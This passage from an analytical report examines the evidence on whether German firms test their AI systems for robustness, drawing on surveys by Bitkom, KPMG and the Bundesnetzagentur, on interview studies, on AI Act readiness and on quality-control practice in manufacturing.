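Defenders of management certificates can reply that this comparison overlooks what the certificates are for. No test before the sale can include every future metal, and a product test goes out of date with the next version, while a good organisation also deals with problems that nobody foresaw. At 13 extra missed defects a day, the plant misses 390 more defects if a disorganised maker takes 30 working days to correct the fault, compared with 65 if a well-run maker takes five.

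This is a good argument for having a management system, but a certificate doesn't show whether the maker needs five days or 30. The buyer can instead ask the maker when performance last fell at a customer's plant, how long the maker took to notice, and how long it took to fix the problem.

Defenders can also point out that audits lead firms to improve their products. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on job-matching software, reports that gaps found in earlier assessments led developers to improve their data, add robustness tests and change the design. It also notes that technical tests during an audit can reveal robustness problems that a document review may miss. These findings therefore support audits that include tests more than they support management certificates.

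Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, set out what a robustness audit should cover. Like Tamponi and colleagues, they start from a specific claim, because evidence about one kind of change doesn't carry over to others.

Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and the comments led to another requirement, on external components and supply chains. The survey shows that practitioners find the requirements sensible, but nobody has yet evaluated in real audits whether using them would identify fragile products.

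The auditor's access also limits what an audit can find. An auditor can measure the camera's detection rate on new metal just by running parts past it, but also needs the training data to check whether it contains test photographs. The pump maker couldn't provide such data for the language model it had bought.

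## What surveys and interviews show about company practice

Finding out how German firms generally test their AI systems requires asking many of them, but the large surveys have mostly covered other topics. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, surveys companies about AI every year. None of the 35 charts in its *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) concerns tests under changed conditions.

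### Concern, policy and tests

Surveys often measure whether managers worry about AI or have signed a policy on responsible AI, but neither shows that a firm tests its systems. For example, a plant manager may worry about the parts camera and sign such a policy without ever having tested the camera in dim light.

Bitkom surveyed 604 firms with at least 20 employees by phone in July and early August 2025. Of these, 36% named poor-quality results among the biggest obstacles to using AI, while 53% named legal uncertainty and 53% a lack of technical know-how. Poor results don't necessarily indicate poor robustness, since a system can also perform badly in ideal conditions. Only 30% of firms that already used AI named poor results, which implies a figure of roughly 39% for the rest. Perhaps AI works better than non-users expect, or perhaps firms that doubt its quality don't adopt it. The state-owned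 development bank KfW (2026) also lists doubts about the safety, maturity and reliability of AI among the main obstacles, along with shortages of skills, time and data.

Bitkom asked firms whether they had rules for using generative AI, for example for employees' use of public AI services. 23% did and 31% planned to. (Bitkom's text gives 36% for firms that hadn't considered the question, while its chart gives 24%. The chart's figure is more plausible because the text's would bring the total to 106%.) A firm that forbids staff to paste customer data into a chatbot would answer yes, although that rule has nothing to do with robustness.

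KPMG's *AI is transforming the German economy faster than expected* (2026), a survey of 480 decision-makers on generative AI, comes closest to asking about practice. It found that 54% of companies rely on continuous monitoring and control of their AI systems, while 37% rely on clearly defined responsibilities and governance structures. At least 17% therefore report monitoring without reporting clear responsibilities, and in those firms it may be unclear who has to act on an alarm. KPMG's announcement doesn't give the wording of the question or the size of the firms, and KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI audits.

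| Source | Who answered, and when | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | 604 firms with 20 or more staff, summer 2025 | 36% see poor results as an obstacle | Concern |
| Bitkom | The same firms | 23% have rules for generative AI | Policy |
| KPMG | 480 decision-makers, published June 2026 | 54% rely on continuous monitoring and control | Reported monitoring |

A line for robustness tests is missing from the table because neither survey published a figure for them.

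### 43 firms with AI in production

Bitkom did not ask about robustness tests, and its sample included too few firms with AI in production to show much about testing in factories. Of the 604 firms, 215 used AI. Among these, 88% used it in customer contact, 57% in marketing and communication, 20% (about 43 firms) in production, and 12% in their own products and services. If half of the firms with AI in production had reported robustness tests, the 95% margin of error would have been about 15 percentage points.

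Many of these firms were also new to AI. The share of firms using it rose from 20% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, which suggests that more than 40% of the users had started within the past year. A firm that installed a camera in the spring may truthfully report no problem with drift because it hasn't yet used the camera through a winter.

The Bundesnetzagentur's *KI in Unternehmen* (2025) covers firms of all sizes, including the small ones missing from Bitkom's survey. Interviewers phoned 808 firms between 14 October and 6 December 2024. The agency weighted the answers to match the German economy, in which more than 80% of firms have fewer than ten employees, so the overall figure of 29% for AI use mostly describes very small firms. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 56% used AI.

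The Bundesnetzagentur's survey mentions testing only once, in its definition of implementation, which includes testing and validation. Two thirds of the firms that use AI said they had implemented it mostly or almost entirely themselves, but a firm could give that answer without having tested anything. Almost half of the AI users had invested nothing in AI in the previous financial year, so they can hardly have paid an outside tester, though their own staff may have tried a few difficult cases.

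### What firms mean by monitoring

Fraunhofer IAIS and KI.NRW, North Rhine-Westphalia's AI platform, interviewed 29 firms between May 2022 and June 2023 for the institute's *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* (2024). MLOps is the set of practices for developing machine-learning software and running it in service. The interviewers paid particular attention to medium-sized firms and asked mostly open questions, which can draw out more than a yes or no.

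Many of the firms covered large parts of the process, but only a few had worked out every phase in depth. Firms often monitored deployed systems only through user feedback on the quality of the predictions. The institute had chosen firms already working on MLOps, so the average firm was probably doing less at the time.

User feedback counts as monitoring, so a firm that relies on it could truthfully have been among KPMG's 54%. But users can report only the problems they see. Inspectors at the parts plant would notice the camera's false alarms but not the defects it misses.

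Studies from outside Germany suggest that some teams collect much more. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 practitioners in seven organisations. These teams systematically recorded signals from the data processing, the model and the application, and tracked customer groups and business results. But organisations willing to discuss their monitoring with researchers are probably better at it than most.

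Practitioners also explain why others do less monitoring. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners worldwide, some mentioned the extra work of learning, connecting, configuring and managing the tools. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioner sources, adds computing and storage costs, delay, the human attention that alarms take up, and the difficulty of connecting monitoring tools to many different production systems. A German plant with machines from four decades would face that last problem, although none of these three studies allows a separate result for Germany.

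### Readiness for the AI Act

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force, Bitkom's *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act* (2024) reported that 21% of firms were looking into the Act and another 3% had already done so intensively. In summer 2025, Bitkom instead asked whether the Act affected the company, so the results are not directly comparable with those from 2024. In the later survey, 30% were still checking and 11% said they had not yet looked into it.

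Few of these firms will have to demonstrate robustness themselves. Article 15 mainly applies to providers, and only 1% of the sample, about six firms, considered themselves providers. Another 23% saw themselves as affected because they use AI. Of the affected firms, 93% expected the Act to cause them a lot of work, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that work they have done.

Many firms also seem to have misunderstood the high-risk categories. Of the 138 affected firms, 97 (about 70%) expected to have at least one high-risk system, and only 2% expected none. Yet only about 30 firms in the whole sample used AI in their HR department, one of the likelier places for a high-risk system. Most firms used it for customer contact, which is usually not high-risk. The interviews took place a year before the Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component, so some answers that were correct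 then may now be wrong.

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a smaller study, asked 15 participants about their actual progress. Of these, 27% reported systematically following developments around the Act, and 40% were experimenting with measures or adapting their processes. One organisation had fully implemented and monitored internal requirements. Even if the 15 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with 0.2% to 32% of all organisations having done so. The study also found that firms still handle compliance largely by hand. This finding is more useful, because it suggests that repeating a robustness assessment after every model update will be expensive.

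Firms can reasonably say that they are waiting for the rules to settle. In July 2026 Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said that too many questions were still open for firms to apply the Act with legal certainty. On robustness the complaint is fair because the standard doesn't exist yet, though Bitkom represents companies that want lighter rules.

### Why firms give up on AI

Six per cent of the firms in the Bundesnetzagentur's survey had tried AI and stopped. They gave these reasons, and could name more than one:

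- lack of time (59%)
- missed goals (58%)
- lack of skilled staff (50%)
- lack of acceptance among employees (9%)
- inadequate technical equipment (5%).

Six per cent of 808 is about 48 firms, so the larger figures have a margin of error of about 14 points. The agency weighted the answers, so the number of firms actually interviewed may differ. "Missed goals" could equally describe a camera that failed on a new batch of metal or a text generator that worked perfectly but saved no time.

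Three quarters of firms still using AI said it had largely met or exceeded their expectations, but this figure excludes firms that had stopped using it. Of the firms that had ever tried AI, about one in six no longer used it (29% of all firms used it and 6% had stopped), and about one in ten had stopped and named missed goals as a reason. Six in ten current users were still trying AI out in pilot projects or individual processes, where robustness problems have had little opportunity to appear.

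Later surveys found similarly positive results. KPMG reports that AI investments met or exceeded expectations at 71% of companies and fell short at 5%. In a 2026 Bitkom survey, which used a stricter measure than satisfaction, 52% of respondents reported that AI had contributed measurably to their company's success.

The market research firm Lünendonk (2025) found that technology was rarely the bottleneck, and blamed failed AI efforts on weak leadership, governance, skills and data quality. Its figures combine German, Austrian and Swiss firms. The distinction between technology and data is also doubtful for robustness. If a model fails because all its training images came from one production line, a manager may well call that a data problem rather than a technology problem.

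### Counting publications instead of firms

Research papers often cite *Artificial Intelligence in Industry 4.0*, a review by Windmann, Schieseck and colleagues (2024), for the claim that poor robustness holds back industrial AI. The review covers 55 publications, including scientific papers, surveys, white papers and standards. It identifies 16 challenges under four themes (system integration, data, workforce and trustworthy AI) and records whether each publication addresses, mentions or omits each challenge.

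Data quality and availability, robustness, interpretability and quality assurance were among the challenges that publications discussed most often. Publications dealt less often with integration and workforce problems, although practitioners, especially in smaller firms, often stress money, the choice of a suitable method and the shortage of skilled staff. Windmann and colleagues see this as a gap between research and what industry needs. The later German surveys support this view, because respondents also ranked lack of time, lack of know-how and legal uncertainty above poor results as obstacles.

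The review counts publications, so it can't show how often a lack of robustness stops a project. Its 55 publications include the German standardisation roadmap and the first part of DIN SPEC 92001, both of which exist partly to promote requirements such as robustness. The count shows only that experts consider the subject important. In their later paper on the Robustness Card, Windmann and colleagues overstate this evidence by citing the review as an empirical study that identifies a lack of trustworthiness as a central barrier.

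Both papers also rely on a 2023 survey by the Boston Consulting Group, in which 68% of manufacturers had begun to introduce AI and only 16% of those had met their targets. The Robustness Card paper concludes that most manufacturers' AI projects fail to meet expectations. These results aren't directly comparable with the 71% and 75% in the German surveys, which cover all kinds of business and many text generators, whereas a manufacturer's target might be 20% less scrap. Some manufacturers may also have missed their targets because their projects weren't finished.

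### Earlier studies of practitioners

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a review of the research, found hardly any studies of how practitioners deal with robustness. The closest was an interview study on running models in production. According to the review, further studies were likely to reveal a gap between the many available methods and those practitioners use, as earlier studies had for fairness.

More was known about attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks on machine-learning systems and how concerned they were about them. The number of defences an organisation had depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to become a target. Practitioners' prior knowledge also influenced how they perceived the threat. Low concern in a survey can therefore mean that a system is safe or that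 the respondent has never heard of the problem. The same is probably true of natural disturbances, which is another reason not to substitute concern for tests.

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn et al., 2023) reports interviews with ten people about safety-critical systems. The participating companies included a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a maker of industrial cameras. These industries are relevant here, but the companies operate in several countries, and ten interviews can't show how common a problem is in any of them.

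Since then, researchers have learned much more about monitoring, but they still have no reliable figure for how many German firms stress-test a system before installing it.

### Few public reports of failures

Failures in service would be the most direct evidence, but well-documented public cases from German industry are hard to find. In the best-documented shortfall, the safe.trAIn train couldn't detect obstacles at 600 metres, but this happened in a research project, not passenger service. Mercedes-Benz withdrew Drive Pilot after selling it, but cited costs and limited customer benefit.

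The scarcity of public failure reports is weak evidence that the systems work. A plant whose inspection camera passes defective brackets has no general duty to publish this, and its customer contract may forbid it. If the brackets lead to a recall, drivers will probably never hear that a camera missed the defect. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, and most inspection cameras are not high-risk.

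Suppose that plants notice half of all serious AI failures, trace a fifth of those to the AI system, and make one in 100 of the traced cases public. Then one failure in 1,000 becomes public, and an absence of public cases would be compatible with almost 3,000 failures. If plants published half of the traced cases, the same absence would rule out more than about 60 failures. Nobody knows the real rates, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that failures are rare or that firms are hiding many of them.

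### Ordinary quality control

Firms may pay more attention to robustness than the Fraunhofer interviews suggest, because quality managers have checked unreliable equipment for decades without calling it AI testing. Someone who runs a tray of known rejects past a camera every morning might well answer "no" when asked about robustness tests. In the car industry, robustness already belongs to the quality department. The German edition of the guide from the industry association VDA, *KI im Qualitätsmanagement* (2026), is for staff in quality assurance and production as well as for data scientists.

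Later production steps also catch errors, so a plant can discover a robustness failure without any AI test. Suppose a new surface finish causes the camera to miss 15 defective brackets a day instead of two, and a third of the missed brackets lack a hole. Assembly workers can't mount those. They used to find two such brackets every three days and now find five a day, so the foreman will probably complain within the week.

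However, the station finds nothing if the new finish hides only scratches. It also reacts only after the AI has failed, while a stress test could have prevented the failure. And if the camera has replaced the final inspection, no one checks the part again before it reaches the customer. Ordinary quality control is therefore a good safeguard only where AI is one of several checks and not the last.

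German firms mostly use AI outside the factory, where no assembly station checks its output. If a service chatbot gives a mechanic the wrong torque for a pump, the mechanic may apply it before anyone notices the error. The claim that companies neglect robustness is therefore more plausible for customer contact than for production, although no survey has tested it in either.

Better survey questions could settle much of the uncertainty about company practice. Interviewers could ask when a firm last checked its AI system against cases with known answers, how many the system got wrong, and what the firm did next, instead of asking whether it tests robustness. A large enough sample is available. The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, received answers from 4,686 firms, 847 of them industrial, for its *Digitalisierungsumfrage 2026* (2026). Even if only 300 of those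 industrial firms used AI, the margin of error would be below six percentage points.
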